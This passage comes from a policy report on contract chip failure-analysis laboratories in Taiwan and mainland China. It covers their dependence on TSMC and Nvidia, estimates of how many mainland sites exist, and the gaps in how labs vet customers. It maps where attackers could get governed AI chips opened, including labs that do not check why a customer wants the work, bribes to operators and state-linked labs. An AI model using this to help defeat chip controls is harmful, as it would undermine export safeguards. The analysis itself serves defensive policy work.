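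Wintech Nano has a laboratory in Singapore, but its parent company is in Suzhou, in mainland China. Authorities there could put pressure on the parent company even if the work took place in Singapore.

### What chipmakers send out

TSMC has its own laboratories but has been an important customer of both MA-tek and Msscorps. According to the Msscorps slides, a foundry buys analysis at three stages. Engineers developing a new process need images and measurements of trial transistors to choose between machines, materials and settings. When the foundry builds a production line, it has to show that each new machine gives the same results as its counterpart on the research line. Once production has started, the foundry orders more analysis to raise the share of chips that work. Almost all of this is material analysis, and the samples do not have to survive it.

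Companies that make chipmaking equipment buy similar work. Msscorps describes how a Silicon Valley firm develops an etching machine at home, demonstrates it at a research factory in Hsinchu, and then has to prove each unit again on the production line. Msscorps wants to do the analysis at every step, which is one reason to have laboratories in both places.

The evidence on what TSMC keeps in-house is thin. In December 2022 people at Taiwanese laboratories said TSMC's new American factory would be able to do its own material analysis, according to a report listed in DIGITIMES's *News tagged IST*. They had reason to know, because their employers stood to lose the business, but they did not speak for TSMC. MA-tek announced its Arizona plan ten months later, so it presumably still expected some work there. Chipmakers also send some sensitive work to outside laboratories. Msscorps earned 53.5%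 of its revenue from advanced manufacturing processes in the third quarter of 2025, and it says it takes part in research on processes not yet in production.

Chip designers send finished products to these laboratories, and Msscorps has set aside an "AI zone" in the Hsinchu area for a single customer. Leou told investors in December 2025 that this customer was using 25% of the zone and would use 75% by June 2026. Leou did not name the customer, but Taipei Times (2025) reported wide speculation that it was Nvidia. If that is right, Msscorps's engineers already practise on the chips most likely to carry built-in controls, with the designer's help.

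### Keeping rivals' samples apart

MA-tek works for both TSMC and Rapidus, which are competing to make 2 nm chips. Evertiq's *MA-tek to build new lab in Hokkaido, Japan* also lists AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI processors, among MA-tek's customers. A laboratory with such clients holds information that each would want about the others.

Physical separation is the most visible precaution. Msscorps's AI zone keeps one customer's work in its own space, and MA-tek's Hokkaido laboratory is at the other end of Japan from the one that serves TSMC in Kumamoto. Msscorps also advertises "strict PIP control" (PIP probably stands for proprietary information protection), but its slides include no details about who can enter a room or open a file.

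Laboratories have gone to court over secrets. MA-tek sued Msscorps for infringing its trade secrets in January 2023. MA-tek lost in March 2024, appealed, and raised its claim to NT$3 million, or about US$95,000. In July 2025 a court in Hsinchu ruled against iST in a dispute over confidential technology with Phoenix Silicon International, a wafer-processing company. Neither claimant was a chipmaker complaining about its samples. The damages MA-tek sought are far smaller than the business a laboratory would lose if a large customer left.

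### What Msscorps would lose

Msscorps's *Individual Financial Statements and Auditor's Annual Review Report* (2026) allows a rough estimate of that loss, though it excludes the Taiwanese parent company's subsidiaries. Two customers, which it calls Company A and Company B, owed 42% of what customers had yet to pay Msscorps at the end of 2025, down from 51% a year earlier. No other customer provided more than 10% of revenue.

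Unpaid bills are an imperfect guide to revenue, because a customer that pays slowly owes more on any given day. Msscorps gives its customers between 30 and 180 days to pay. Quartr reports that "major customers" provided 33% of the whole group's revenue, but these may be the customers whose sales the auditor chose to check, who are not necessarily the largest.

The accounts seem to show that Company A provides more than 10% of the parent's revenue, which is at least NT$166 million a year. The parent's gross profit in 2025 was NT$163 million. Wages and depreciation made up 87% of its direct costs, and neither falls quickly when orders stop. Losing Company A could therefore wipe out the parent's gross profit, and the parent already made a net loss of NT$37 million that year. It also owed more within the next 12 months than it held in cash and other short-term assets.

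The group has since recovered somewhat and made a profit in the second quarter of 2026, according to Quartr's *Msscorps (6830) Q2 2026 earnings summary*. But losing either of its two largest customers would still cause it serious trouble.

TSMC is an obvious candidate for customer A or B, since DIGITIMES's *News tagged MSSCORPS* includes a 2023 report that TSMC's orders had increased Msscorps's revenue. The customer in the AI zone is almost certainly neither A nor B, because Leou placed it in the top ten for 2025 and expected it to enter the top five in 2026. If it is Nvidia, the designer of the chips most likely to carry controls provided less than a tenth of the parent's revenue. Nvidia alone would then have less influence over Msscorps than TSMC, which makes its chips.

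### Whether dependence deters misconduct

Deterrence could work even if Nvidia is not a laboratory's largest customer. TSMC would probably manufacture any governed chip that Nvidia designs, and opening one would expose TSMC's process as well as Nvidia's circuits. TSMC would therefore have its own reasons to stop sending work to a laboratory that helped an attacker do this. Equipment makers that want to sell to TSMC might do the same, and so might other chip designers, who would wonder what had happened to their own samples. MA-tek, iST and Msscorps sell many of the same services, so a chipmaker that left one could take much of its work to another.

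The laboratory could not easily replace the chipmaker as a customer. It has borrowed money to buy machines that only leading-edge customers need, and in some cases has installed them next to a particular factory. For its owners, even a small chance of being caught helping with an attack should outweigh the fee from any ordinary job.

This reasoning is persuasive when senior managers make a deliberate decision, but much less so in other situations, starting with an attacker who hides what the job is for. MA-tek's revenue averages about NT$650,000 (US$21,000) per client, and a typical client must pay less than that because TSMC and a few others pay far more. An older profile of its Japanese subsidiary, CareerCross' *日本マーテック株式会社*, describes about 4,000 jobs a month for more than 800 companies, with results in as little as 24 hours. MA-tek had ten laboratories then and has more now. With so many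 jobs, managers may not realise that one works against the interests of TSMC or Nvidia, and so may not consider what they could lose.

Reverse engineering adds to the difficulty, as patent work does at EAG. MA-tek sells it, and so does Msscorps, under the name "IC Reverse". Large chipmakers still send these companies work, perhaps because they also want to know what is inside their competitors' products. So a laboratory cannot assume that it will lose a client by opening that client's chip for somebody else. It would have to recognise when a competitor's study becomes an attack on a security feature, and the early steps of the two jobs can be identical.

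An employee acting alone has different incentives from the company. An operator who examines an extra chip during a night shift risks being fired and possibly prosecuted, but the company bears the loss of the customer. A bribe that would mean little to MA-tek could exceed several years of the operator's pay. Access controls and records of machine use would do more to prevent such unauthorized work than the company's dependence on TSMC.

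A rich enough attacker might also offer a laboratory more than chipmakers pay it. In the Malaysian case that CNAS describes, the smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips. At an illustrative $30,000 each, the order would be worth $72 million, slightly more than Msscorps's 2025 revenue. Few smugglers could pay a laboratory that much, but a government might consider it a reasonable price for a key usable on many thousands of chips. Falling margins could make such an offer more tempting, although nothing in the accounts suggests that any of these companies has received one.

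Dependence on mainland Chinese customers could also make a laboratory reluctant to refuse them. Msscorps told investors that its exposure to mainland China "continues to rise", and Leou expected its overseas units to provide about 35% of revenue in 2026, up from 21% in the third quarter of 2025. Leou named demand from Chinese chipmakers as a main source of growth. Msscorps could be in that position if mainland customers became as important to it as Company A and Company B. The audited accounts don't show how close it is to that point, because they assign 95% of the parent's revenue to "Asia", a category that includes both TSMC and any customer in Shanghai.

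The argument does not apply to a laboratory without large foreign clients. A small private firm, a university or a state institute might own a suitable ion beam and have no TSMC orders to lose. An attacker with a choice would presumably go to one of these laboratories first, and would need MA-tek or Msscorps only for work that they could not do.

Company accounts would probably not reveal an attack even if one had taken place. Msscorps identifies its main customers only by letter and reports all its revenue on a single line, "testing and analysis services", so extracting a key would look the same in the accounts as measuring a film. Its auditor, Deloitte, looked more closely at customers whose orders were growing unusually fast or who took longer to pay, a group that provided about a fifth of revenue. To confirm that these sales were real, Deloitte checked whether the purchases were reasonable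 for companies of that size and sampled customer information forms, service orders, acceptance letters and invoices. A customer who ordered an attack on a governed chip, received the report and paid on time would pass these checks.

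## How many laboratories operate in mainland China

At least five companies run contract laboratories for chip analysis in mainland China, at 12 or more sites. The true totals are almost certainly higher, perhaps several times higher, because the two companies with the fullest public accounts earn only a small part of the market's revenue. Far fewer sites can do the most delicate work, such as circuit edit and nanoprobing. Wintech Nano's headquarters in Suzhou probably offers both, but its filings do not confirm this, and the evidence for every other site is weaker.

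This count includes companies that sell chip failure analysis to outside customers and have at least one laboratory on the mainland. A site qualifies if a company document or a published report places a laboratory there. Several buildings in one city count as one site because filings rarely distinguish between them. A site counts as having both circuit edit and nanoprobing only if a document links both services to that location. A company-wide service list is not enough, since a group may keep its only suitable machine in another country.

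These rules exclude chipmakers' own laboratories and universities that sell time on their microscopes, because neither is a contract laboratory in the usual sense, though either might interest an attacker.

### The known sites

Most of the evidence comes from the laboratories' owners. Wintech names its sites and services in its annual report summary. Sushi Testing (苏试试验), a listed company also headquartered in Suzhou, describes its chip laboratories in its half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (2026). EAG announced its Shanghai laboratory in an undated notice, *EAG Laboratories Launches New Laboratory in China*. For the two Taiwanese companies, the sources are an account of MA-tek by the Japanese trade agency JETRO and Taiwanese press reports on Msscorps.

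| Owner | Mainland sites | Services shown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wintech Nano | Suzhou, Nanjing, Fujian, Shenzhen, Qingdao, Beijing | Failure and material analysis, circuit edit and nanoprobing, for the company as a whole | Wintech |
| Sushi Testing | Shanghai, Shenzhen, Suzhou | Failure and material analysis, reliability tests and circuit edit, for the three sites together | Sushi Testing |
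| Eurofins EAG | Shanghai | Electron microscopy, ion-beam cutting and surface analysis | EAG Laboratories |
| MA-tek | At least one, city not given | Circuit edit, for the company as a whole | JETRO, eTesters |
| Msscorps | Shenzhen | Mainly material analysis, with some circuit edit, for the company as a whole | Chen and Hsiao, Msscorps |

A stricter rule would require proof that the mainland site itself does failure analysis. That would exclude EAG, whose notice describes only imaging and material analysis, and leave MA-tek and Msscorps uncertain. Wintech and Sushi Testing would remain, with nine sites.

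Wintech accounts for six of the 12 sites, but it may have more. One entry in its list, Fujian, is a province and could stand for more than one city. The list also ends with a Chinese word that can mean "and other places" or just mark the end of a list.

The company explains why it has so many laboratories in its plan for a new share issue, 胜科纳米's *2026年度向特定对象发行A股股票预案* (2026). Customers want results quickly, so a laboratory can serve only a limited area. Wintech looks for places where chip firms cluster and local policy is favourable, then equips each branch to suit local industry and customers. The Qingdao laboratory, for example, opened in 2024 and has won business from Goertek, an electronics manufacturer nearby. Such a branch has little reason to own a circuit-edit machine if local customers seldom need one, because it could send the occasional chip to Suzhou.

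Suzhou is the most likely place to have the full set of tools. Wintech describes its laboratory there as a complete platform and used it as the model for its branches. The company also plans to concentrate its newest equipment in Suzhou, including more nanoprobing tools, which it calls its fourth-generation line. Wintech claims to have been the first commercial laboratory in mainland China to probe single transistors, so at least one of its six sites presumably already has nanoprobing equipment.

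The location of the circuit-edit machines is less clear. Circuit edit was the first service Wintech's founder sold, but the founder started in Singapore in 2004 and opened in Suzhou only in 2012. Wintech still lists circuit edit among its services and earns nearly nine-tenths of its revenue on the mainland, so it would probably want a machine there, though this does not prove that it has one.

### The laboratory that iST sold

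Sushi Testing bought the Shanghai business of the Taiwanese company iST in 2019 and kept iST's Chinese name, 宜特, as part of the business's new name. A count by brand could therefore credit iST with a mainland laboratory it has sold, or count the same laboratory twice, once under each owner.

The buyer, Sushi Testing, began in 1956 as a test-instrument factory and still makes machines that shake, heat, freeze and spray products to see whether they survive. It also runs laboratories that do such tests for a fee. In the first half of 2026, these tests brought in 52% of its revenue, and chip analysis brought in 16%, or 171 million yuan (US$24 million at about seven yuan to the dollar). The purchase allowed the group to test products from the chip to the finished car or aircraft.

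Sushi Testing puts circuit edit first in its list of chip services, ahead of failure analysis, reliability tests and material analysis. The list also includes ion-beam cutting, transmission electron microscopy and destructive analysis of chips made with advanced processes. It doesn't mention nanoprobing, but some laboratories would include that under "electrical failure analysis", which is listed, so the omission is only moderate evidence that Sushi Testing lacks the equipment.

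The company has chip laboratories in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Suzhou, and has chosen to have each specialise in certain industries and serve its local market. The three are therefore unlikely to have the same machines. Shanghai is the most likely location for circuit edit because it was the original iST business, but the half-year report does not give a location for the service.

The group's chip analysis business had a gross margin of 42% in the first half of 2026, 5.5 percentage points higher than a year earlier and well above the 2025 margins of MA-tek, iST and Msscorps, though the companies may classify their costs differently. Still, Sushi Testing doesn't appear to be short of ordinary work, and it says new capacity is gradually coming into use. It says it wants to pursue applications including AI computing chips, car electronics and silicon photonics (chips that carry data as light).

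### Foreign-owned laboratories

According to EAG's notice, the company's new Shanghai laboratory opened with a transmission electron microscope that can resolve details smaller than an atom, ion-beam tools with built-in electron microscopes, and a secondary ion mass spectrometer. EAG also says the laboratory "broadens EAG Shanghai's capabilities", so it already had an operation in the city. This report counts the two as one site.

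Circuit edit requires more than an ion-beam tool. EAG advertises the Shanghai machines for imaging and analysis and does not mention circuit edit or nanoprobing, though it sells both elsewhere. Customers in Shanghai may have to send chips abroad for those services. The notice is undated, so EAG may have added them since.

MA-tek could change the totals more than EAG could. The count includes only one of its 16 laboratories because JETRO describes MA-tek as having a presence in mainland China but doesn't say how large it is. MA-tek sells circuit edit, so a mainland branch with the right machine could also raise the narrowest count. Msscorps's new laboratory in Shenzhen probably does mostly imaging, since the company earns most of its revenue from material analysis.

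### Laboratories missing from the table

At least four other organisations probably belong in the table. Giga Force is a chip-testing company in Shanghai, and CTI is a large commercial testing group. Wang's *试验设备和服务双轮驱动* (2025), a stockbroker's report from Shanghai Securities, names CEPREI, a research institute under China's industry ministry, and GRGT, a state-owned testing company, as competitors of Sushi Testing in environmental and reliability testing. That does not show that they open chips, but CEPREI is a reliability institute that tests and analyses everything from materials to complete systems, so it probably examines failed components. Adding the four would raise the number of companies to nine and the number of sites by at least four.

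The register of China's national accreditation service (CNAS, unrelated to the Washington think tank with the same initials) would be the best source for a fuller count. Accreditation means that assessors have checked a laboratory's competence in particular tests. Chip companies often require it of suppliers, and Wintech is accredited for more than 90 tests. The 12 known sites come from company documents and press reports rather than the register, so searching it would very likely add more.

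A register of accredited laboratories would still miss some relevant services. Accreditation bodies approve tests and measurements, whereas the purpose of circuit edit is to change the chip, so a laboratory could presumably sell it for years without an entry. China's separate system of official approval for testing organisations is far too broad, because very few of the organisations it covers have anything to do with chips. Sushi Testing cites a total of 54,340 approved organisations at the end of 2025, with 1.6 million staff.

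### What the market figures suggest

Market estimates suggest how much the table misses. QY Research, a market research firm, puts the mainland market for third-party failure and material analysis at 5.49 billion yuan (US$780 million) in 2025. Wintech earned 454 million yuan of that, a share of 8.26%. Sushi Testing does not report failure and material analysis separately, but all its chip work brought in roughly 310 million yuan in 2025, judging by its first-half figure. Even if all of that came from failure and material analysis, the two companies would have only 14% of the market.

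If the estimate is right, other companies must therefore earn at least 86% of the revenue. Some of them, such as MA-tek, are already in the table, but a few more Taiwanese branches are unlikely to account for all of it. Wintech describes itself as one of the larger companies in the field. If none were larger, it would take at least 13 companies to earn all the revenue. A few larger rivals would lower that minimum, but a market usually also has many small firms, which would raise the actual number.

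JW Insights, a Chinese semiconductor consultancy, gives a much higher figure than QY Research. It put the whole mainland market for third-party semiconductor analysis at 10.42 billion yuan in 2024 and forecast 12.55 billion (US$1.8 billion) for 2025 and 18.15 billion for 2027. The figures differ mainly because QY Research excludes reliability testing, while JW Insights covers the whole field. QY Research was also estimating a year that had ended, whereas Wintech quotes JW Insights' 2025 figure as a forecast.

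If the two estimates are otherwise consistent, failure and material analysis make up 44% of the wider market, and reliability and other tests make up the remaining 56%. That split is plausible, but Wintech quotes both totals without giving their methods, so part of the gap could come from different estimates of how much chip companies spend.

Wintech's mainland revenue is 3.7% of JW Insights' total for the wider market, less than half the share Wintech reports. The company uses the narrower market in its annual report to describe its position in the industry, and the wider one in its share-issue plan to show investors how much room there is to grow. Both uses are legitimate, since nearly all of its mainland revenue comes from failure and material analysis. A reader who mixed up the two markets could easily conclude that there are twice as many laboratories able to open a chip as there are.

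Wang quotes a third figure, a forecast from China's semiconductor industry association of 18 to 20 billion yuan in 2027 for third-party laboratory analysis of integrated circuits. This is close to JW Insights' number for the same year, but it adds little because the two may share data.

### From revenue to a number of sites

Estimating the number of laboratories from market share requires an assumption about revenue per site. Wintech has six mainland sites and 8.26% of the narrower market. If every competitor earned as much per site as Wintech does, that market would have 6 ÷ 0.0826, or about 73 sites.

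The weakness is the assumption about revenue per site. Wintech's average is 76 million yuan, but that combines a large headquarters in Suzhou with much smaller branches. If Suzhou earned two-thirds of the revenue, to take an illustrative split, it would bring in 303 million yuan a year and each of the other five sites about 30 million. The mainland would then have about 23 sites in total if all Wintech's competitors ran laboratories the size of Suzhou's, and about 170 if they ran laboratories the size of a Wintech branch. Wintech does not publish revenue by site, so the true split could produce an even wider range.

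New laboratories also distort the figure. Wintech's Qingdao site opened only in 2024, and a laboratory that is still looking for customers earns very little but counts as a full site. This lowers Wintech's average revenue per site and raises the estimated number of laboratories run by other companies.

The market estimate might also include spending on work done outside the mainland, since a designer in Shenzhen may send a difficult chip to Hsinchu or Singapore. Wintech sends some jobs to other laboratories when its own machines are full. If both companies report the income from those jobs, the market looks larger than what customers spent.

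Using Sushi Testing instead of Wintech gives a different estimate, of about 120 sites. Sushi Testing's three chip laboratories earned an average of about 103 million yuan each in 2025. Their work includes reliability testing, so the estimate divides the size of JW Insights' wider market by that average. Many of these sites might own ovens and power supplies but no ion beam.

These calculations make it unlikely that 12 is close to the full number, which could be anywhere from a few dozen sites to well over a hundred. They don't show how many of those sites could work on an advanced AI chip, because a laboratory that measures film thickness on a 90 nm wafer counts the same as one that probes transistors on a 5 nm processor.

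Wintech's claim to have been first with nanoprobing, around 2024, is more useful for that purpose. If it is true, any other mainland contract laboratory with nanoprobing has had it for only two or three years. Wintech has an obvious interest in claiming to be first, and it may be defining commercial laboratories narrowly or ignoring Taiwanese-owned branches. But competitors could easily challenge a false claim, and Wintech also says a severe shortage of trained specialists constrains the whole industry. The number of mainland contract sites with both nanoprobing and circuit edit is therefore more likely a handful than several dozen.

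### Owners and customers

Both of the mainland companies with detailed accounts are under private control. Li Xiaomin, Wintech's founder and chairman, owns 39% of the shares directly and controls 54% including the holdings of four affiliated shareholders. Several of the other large shareholders are investment funds, including one set up to back nanotechnology in the Suzhou Industrial Park. Wintech does not classify any of its ten largest shareholders as a state-owned company, although a fund outside that category can still have public money in it.

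Sushi Testing's ownership is less direct. The old instrument factory, which became a cooperative owned by its shareholders in 1998, holds 32% of the listed company. The chairman, Zhong Qionghua, holds 34% of the factory. Based on the holdings Wang lists, Zhong controls the group with an economic interest of about 11%.

Sushi Testing also has ties to the defence industry. Its customers include the state aircraft maker AVIC and the state shipbuilder CSSC, and aerospace companies provided a sixth of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Wang reports that the company holds a licence for classified military work and that its environmental-testing subsidiaries in Suzhou, Beijing and Nanjing hold a higher grade of the same licence. One of its deputy general managers, who held the post until March 2025, had previously managed equipment research for the Chinese military.

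None of this shows that the former iST laboratories do military work. Wang does not name them among the licence holders, and the chip customers in the broker's report, Black Sesame and Horizon Robotics, are commercial companies that design processors for driver assistance. But the group already has staff and procedures for handling secret projects, so a government customer would find it easier to place a sensitive job there than at a company that had never done such work.

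The laboratories also benefit from state support. Sushi Testing's chip subsidiaries in Shanghai and Shenzhen have received a tax credit for integrated-circuit companies since 2024. Sushi Testing recorded 1.4 million yuan from the credit in the first half of 2026, which is small compared with the 171 million yuan the subsidiaries earned from customers. CEPREI is a government institute and GRGT is a state-owned company, so both are closer to the state. An official who wanted a chip opened might go to either of them, or to a military laboratory, before approaching a private firm with foreign clients.

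Wintech's share-issue plan lists the American chip designers Qualcomm and Broadcom, and the American chipmaking-equipment maker Applied Materials, as companies it has served. Foreign clients like these would have good reason to leave if Wintech helped someone attack a designer's chip. However, customers outside the mainland provided less than 12% of Wintech's revenue in 2025, so losing all of them would hurt the company but not threaten it the way losing Company A might threaten Msscorps. Some of the mainland revenue may come from foreign firms' Chinese subsidiaries, in which case Wintech would have somewhat more to lose.

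Wintech has served more than 2,000 customers, including chip designers, foundries, packaging firms, equipment makers and universities. In its annual report, it argues that more of them should become "labless", meaning that they would send most or all of their analysis to outside laboratories. Wintech coined the word on the model of "fabless", the industry's term for chip designers without factories, such as Nvidia. If more companies do this, contract laboratories will receive more chips from more designers, and their engineers will get more practice on the newest designs.

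### Wintech's expansion

In April 2026 Wintech's board approved a plan to raise up to 1.21 billion yuan by selling new shares. The two largest projects it would fund are a new laboratory building in Qingdao and an upgrade of the Suzhou headquarters, which budget 288 million and 412 million yuan for machines and their installation. The total of 700 million yuan (US$100 million) equals 63% of the book value of all the buildings and equipment Wintech owned at the end of 2025.

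The Suzhou budget matters more for work on advanced chips. Wintech would spend it on nanoprobing and on a fifth-generation line that is still in development. According to a quarterly report published with the annual report summary, that line is for analysing computing chips and high-end memory, the two main components of an AI processor package. At an illustrative US$3 million per machine, the 412 million yuan budget would buy about 20 large instruments. Wintech does not itemise the budget, so it is unclear whether any of them would be for circuit edit.

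None of this would change the site count much, because the Suzhou project uses space that Wintech already occupies and Qingdao already has a laboratory. The mainland's ability to analyse advanced chips could therefore grow considerably while the number of sites stayed the same, which is another reason the site count is a poor measure of capability.

The remaining projects were a laboratory and research centre in Singapore, with an equipment budget of 120 million yuan, and a system to apply AI to chip analysis, with 39 million. The second project would train models on Wintech's past cases to recognise defects, propose a sequence of tests and draft reports. Wintech wants to depend less on its experts' individual experience. If this works, scarce specialists could handle more jobs, but an operator would still be needed to steer an ion beam around a live circuit.

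In August Wintech dropped the Singapore laboratory from the projects its share sale would fund and cut the maximum it would raise to 1.03 billion yuan. According to 胜科纳米's *关于2026年度向特定对象发行A股股票预案及相关文件修订情况说明的公告* (2026), approval for overseas investment might have delayed the rest of the sale. The company still intends to build the Singapore laboratory with its own or borrowed money. The mainland budgets did not change.

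Money is one constraint on the plan. Wintech's revenue grew by 28% in 2025 to 530 million yuan, but its profit fell by 24% to 62 million, and profit fell by another 36% in the first quarter of 2026. The company blames depreciation on its new headquarters and machines, and higher research spending, especially for the fifth line. It warns investors that the new projects will add depreciation and that customers may not fill the extra capacity. Access to equipment is another constraint. Wintech acknowledges that American, European, Japanese and Korean firms have a clear lead, so export controls could delay some purchases or force it to choose other machines.

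When Wintech revised the plan in August, the sale still needed approval from the Shanghai Stock Exchange and registration with China's securities regulator. For its financial projections, the company assumed the sale would close at the end of October 2026. Each mainland project should take two years to build, so the laboratories will not be complete before late 2028 unless Wintech starts early with its own money.

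## How the laboratories screen their customers

Eurofins EAG accepts chips by ordinary post. According to EAG's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a customer fills in an online inquiry, discusses the job with staff and, if EAG can help, receives a quote with a shipping address. The receiving team registers the sample, puts it in a queue and assigns it to an operator. The customer can pay by purchase order or credit card. EAG doesn't mention checking who the customer is, whether they own the chip or why they want it opened.

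To keep attackers out, a laboratory would need to know those three things and be free to refuse the job. Most of the public evidence comes from terms of service, order forms and annual reports, which show what a laboratory has committed to on paper. Its staff may do more or less in practice.

### EAG's terms

The fullest contract is Eurofins EAG's *Terms & Conditions* (2018), though the posted version cites shipping rules from 2020 and so must be newer than its date suggests. EAG agrees to "perform analyses for any entity requesting our services", but at its own discretion, so it can decline a job. The clause is probably meant to prevent clients from claiming that they were owed exclusivity, since EAG works for competing firms. A client that wants exclusivity has to negotiate a signed agreement listing the restricted services, periods and entities. A chip designer could perhaps use such an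 agreement to stop EAG from opening the designer's chips for others.

EAG asks for little assurance that a customer has a right to the sample. Each side states that, "to the best of its knowledge", it may disclose its confidential information to the other without violating anyone's rights. EAG counts designs and product samples as confidential information, so a customer who knowingly sent stolen layout data would break this promise. A customer who bought a governed chip from a reseller probably would not, because a product on open sale is hardly the buyer's confidential information, and the promise covers the right to disclose it, not the right to open or alter it. EAG also agrees that whatever survives the tests remains the customer's property, which assumes that the customer owned the sample.

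EAG requires customers to declare any substance they know or suspect to be hazardous, and to warrant that they have packed and shipped it lawfully. A supplement for customers who visit an EAG facility adds a general duty to obey the law and requires at least $1 million of liability insurance. Neither requirement applies to customers who only send in a chip.

If a third party sues EAG because of a customer's negligence or wilful misconduct, the customer has to cover the cost. An established company would take that seriously, but a shell company could close to avoid paying.

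EAG doesn't ask what the results are for. Its confidentiality clause refers to "the Purpose", but EAG never defines it. The same clause forbids each side from disassembling or reverse engineering the other's confidential information. Taken literally, that would stop EAG from delayering a confidential sample even when the customer had paid for it. Both passages seem to come from a standard nondisclosure agreement, so their exact wording is weak evidence of EAG's policy.

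EAG's website also hosts the contract of a smaller laboratory, Precision TEM's *Terms & Conditions* (2020). It has almost the same "any entity" clause but no promise about the customer's right to the sample. The two contracts share so much wording that they count as little more than one piece of evidence about the industry.

The parent group, Eurofins, goes slightly further. Its *General Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) require the customer to cover third-party claims arising from materials it supplied, and require both sides to follow Eurofins's ethics policies. Eurofins may stop work if those policies are breached. The copy of the terms on the website of Viracor, its medical-testing unit, has the placeholder "[link]" where the address of the policies should be. These terms probably don't apply to EAG's customers, because EAG treats its own terms, its quotation and the customer's acceptance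 as the entire agreement.

### Order forms at smaller providers

Order forms are closer to daily practice because they collect what an operator needs before starting work. Empa, a Swiss federal research institute, modifies chips with a focused ion beam (FIB). On its *Checklist for Chip Modifications by FIB*, the customer gives the number of metal layers and the coordinates of every cut and connection. The layout file must include even the small pieces of unconnected metal that fill gaps in the wiring. Empa refuses to modify a chip if the customer doesn't know whether its wires are aluminium or copper.

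That refusal is presumably technical, because the two metals behave differently under the beam. It also excludes customers who know almost nothing about the chip. An attacker could avoid it by opening another sample and analysing the metal.

The nanotechnology centre of Taiwan's National Chiao Tung University (國立交通大學奈米中心) takes outside work, including from companies. On its order form, *聚焦離子束與電子束顯微系統（FIB/SEM）委託代工申請單/報價單* (2023), customers give a name, contact details and, for companies, a tax number. They also describe each layer of the sample and draw the area to work on. The services include cutting slices for electron microscopy and depositing platinum wires with the microscope's beam. The centre does not accept restricted materials, most likely to protect the microscope.

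The tax number is the closest thing to an identity check on any of these laboratories' forms. Staff could use it to look up the firm quickly in Taiwan's public company register, although the centre probably wants the number for the invoice. The centre also tells customers that the service produces no research results and therefore raises no question of who owns intellectual property. That settles any claim by the university, but it doesn't address the intellectual property of the chip's designer, which is at stake if the customer is somebody else.

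The University of Florida comes closer to asking about rights. On its *RSC Sample Drop-Off Form* (2023), a customer ticks yes or no to whether the sample is hazardous, whether it is "subject to intellectual property protocol" and whether it is under export controls. The customer must already have an approved service request. Staff probably use the answers to decide how to store the sample and who may handle it, and an attacker would answer no to all three questions.

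### MA-tek, iST and Wintech

MA-tek and iST advertise their services and certificates widely, but no terms of service, order form or policy on accepting customers has been found for either company, though both almost certainly have such documents. Msscorps keeps customer information forms and service orders, which is publicly known only because its auditor described checking them.

As a listed company, Wintech has to describe how it does business. Its sales staff find customers through direct approaches, referrals and conferences, and keep a basic information sheet on each customer to track changes in its needs. Each customer's payment deadline depends on its payment method, finances, reputation and past dealings with Wintech.

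Wintech learns who its customers are and something about their standing, but mainly to find out what they will buy and whether they will pay. Its sales staff might worry less about a well-funded front company that paid in advance than about an honest start-up that was short of cash.

Wintech describes stricter checks on its suppliers. Its purchasing department investigates whether a new supplier is suitable before choosing it. Wintech's own customers include leading chip companies, which examine a laboratory's capacity, quality and technical level before they sign a contract, and expect it to keep their secrets. Wintech tells investors that these checks make it hard for new laboratories to enter the market.

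In this account, customers investigate laboratories at each step, while laboratories check little about customers except their credit. This is because a chip designer that picks a bad laboratory could lose its secrets or receive a wrong diagnosis, whereas a laboratory that picks a bad customer usually loses only the fee. An attack on a governed chip is an unusual case because it would mostly harm the chip's designer, who takes no part in the transaction.

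### Answers to the four questions

In the table, "none found" means no public statement on the point was found. The laboratory may still have a rule in an internal manual or an unpublished contract.

| Provider | Checks the customer's identity | Requires a right to the sample | Asks the purpose | Reserves a right to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofins EAG | None found; takes contact and payment details | Only a right to disclose confidential information, as far as the customer knows | None found | Yes, at its discretion |
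| Precision TEM | None found | None found | None found | Yes, at its discretion |
| MA-tek | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| iST | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Wintech | Keeps an information sheet and assesses credit | None found | Asks what analysis the customer needs | None found |
| Empa | None found | None found | Asks where to cut and connect | If the type of metal is unknown |
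| 國立交通大學奈米中心 | Asks for a name and company tax number | None found | Asks which operation to perform | For restricted materials |
| University of Florida | Asks for a name and employer | Asks whether intellectual-property rules apply | None found | Requires an approved request |

The gaps in the last column matter least, because a business can normally decline an order before agreeing to a contract. The third column is more informative, because it shows that several providers ask what the customer wants done, which they need to know to do the work, but none is on record as asking why the customer wants it.

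### What the certificates cover

Laboratories advertise their certificates prominently, and a reader could take a long list as a sign of careful screening. Eurofins EAG cites ISO 9001, ISO 17025 and ISO 27001. An older profile of MA-tek lists ISO 9001 and a version of ISO 17025 from IECQ, an international certification scheme for electronic components. iST (宜特科技) names IECQ and the German certifier TÜV NORD in a recruitment notice, *114年度徵才活動* (2025).

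ISO 9001 is a general standard for quality management. ISO 17025 is specific to laboratories and covers whether their staff are competent, their instruments calibrated and their results sound. It also requires a laboratory to review each request before accepting it, to make sure that it understands what the customer wants and can provide it. A request for work that is part of an attack could pass this review if the customer described the work clearly and the laboratory had the right ion beam.

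An organisation certified to ISO 27001, the information security standard, has a system for keeping information confidential, accurate and available to those who need it. This lowers the risk that a rival will see a customer's layout data. It also helps protect governed chips, because it is harder for an outsider to steal a customer's files and use them to attack that customer's chip. But certification does not establish whether the customer obtained its information honestly.

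EAG also holds certifications from the US Defense Logistics Agency for two sets of military test methods, one for individual components such as transistors and one for microcircuits. The certifications concern how EAG performs the tests.

ITAR, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, is the entry on EAG's list that sounds most like screening. Eurofins EAG (2017) described its laboratories as ITAR-registered, and in its 2024 service list it described them as compliant. These State Department rules cover defence articles, such as electronics designed for a missile, and technical data about them. A commercial AI processor normally falls under separate Commerce Department rules, so the claim is little evidence of how EAG would treat one. It does suggest that EAG has procedures for keeping some samples away from some employees, and staff who understand export controls.

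Element's *Trade Compliance Questionnaire* (2022) shows how thorough such a check can be. Element is a testing company rather than a chip laboratory, and the form comes from its site in Broken Arrow, Oklahoma. The customer must give the item's export classification, the system it will go into, its final user and the country where it will end up. The customer must also state whether the item has any connection to missiles or to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The customer signs the form, and an export compliance officer at Element must approve it.

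Element wants these answers even from customers who don't plan to export anything, because foreign employees or visitors at its site might see the item. It warns that it may not be able to quote a price or discuss the technical details until the customer returns the form.

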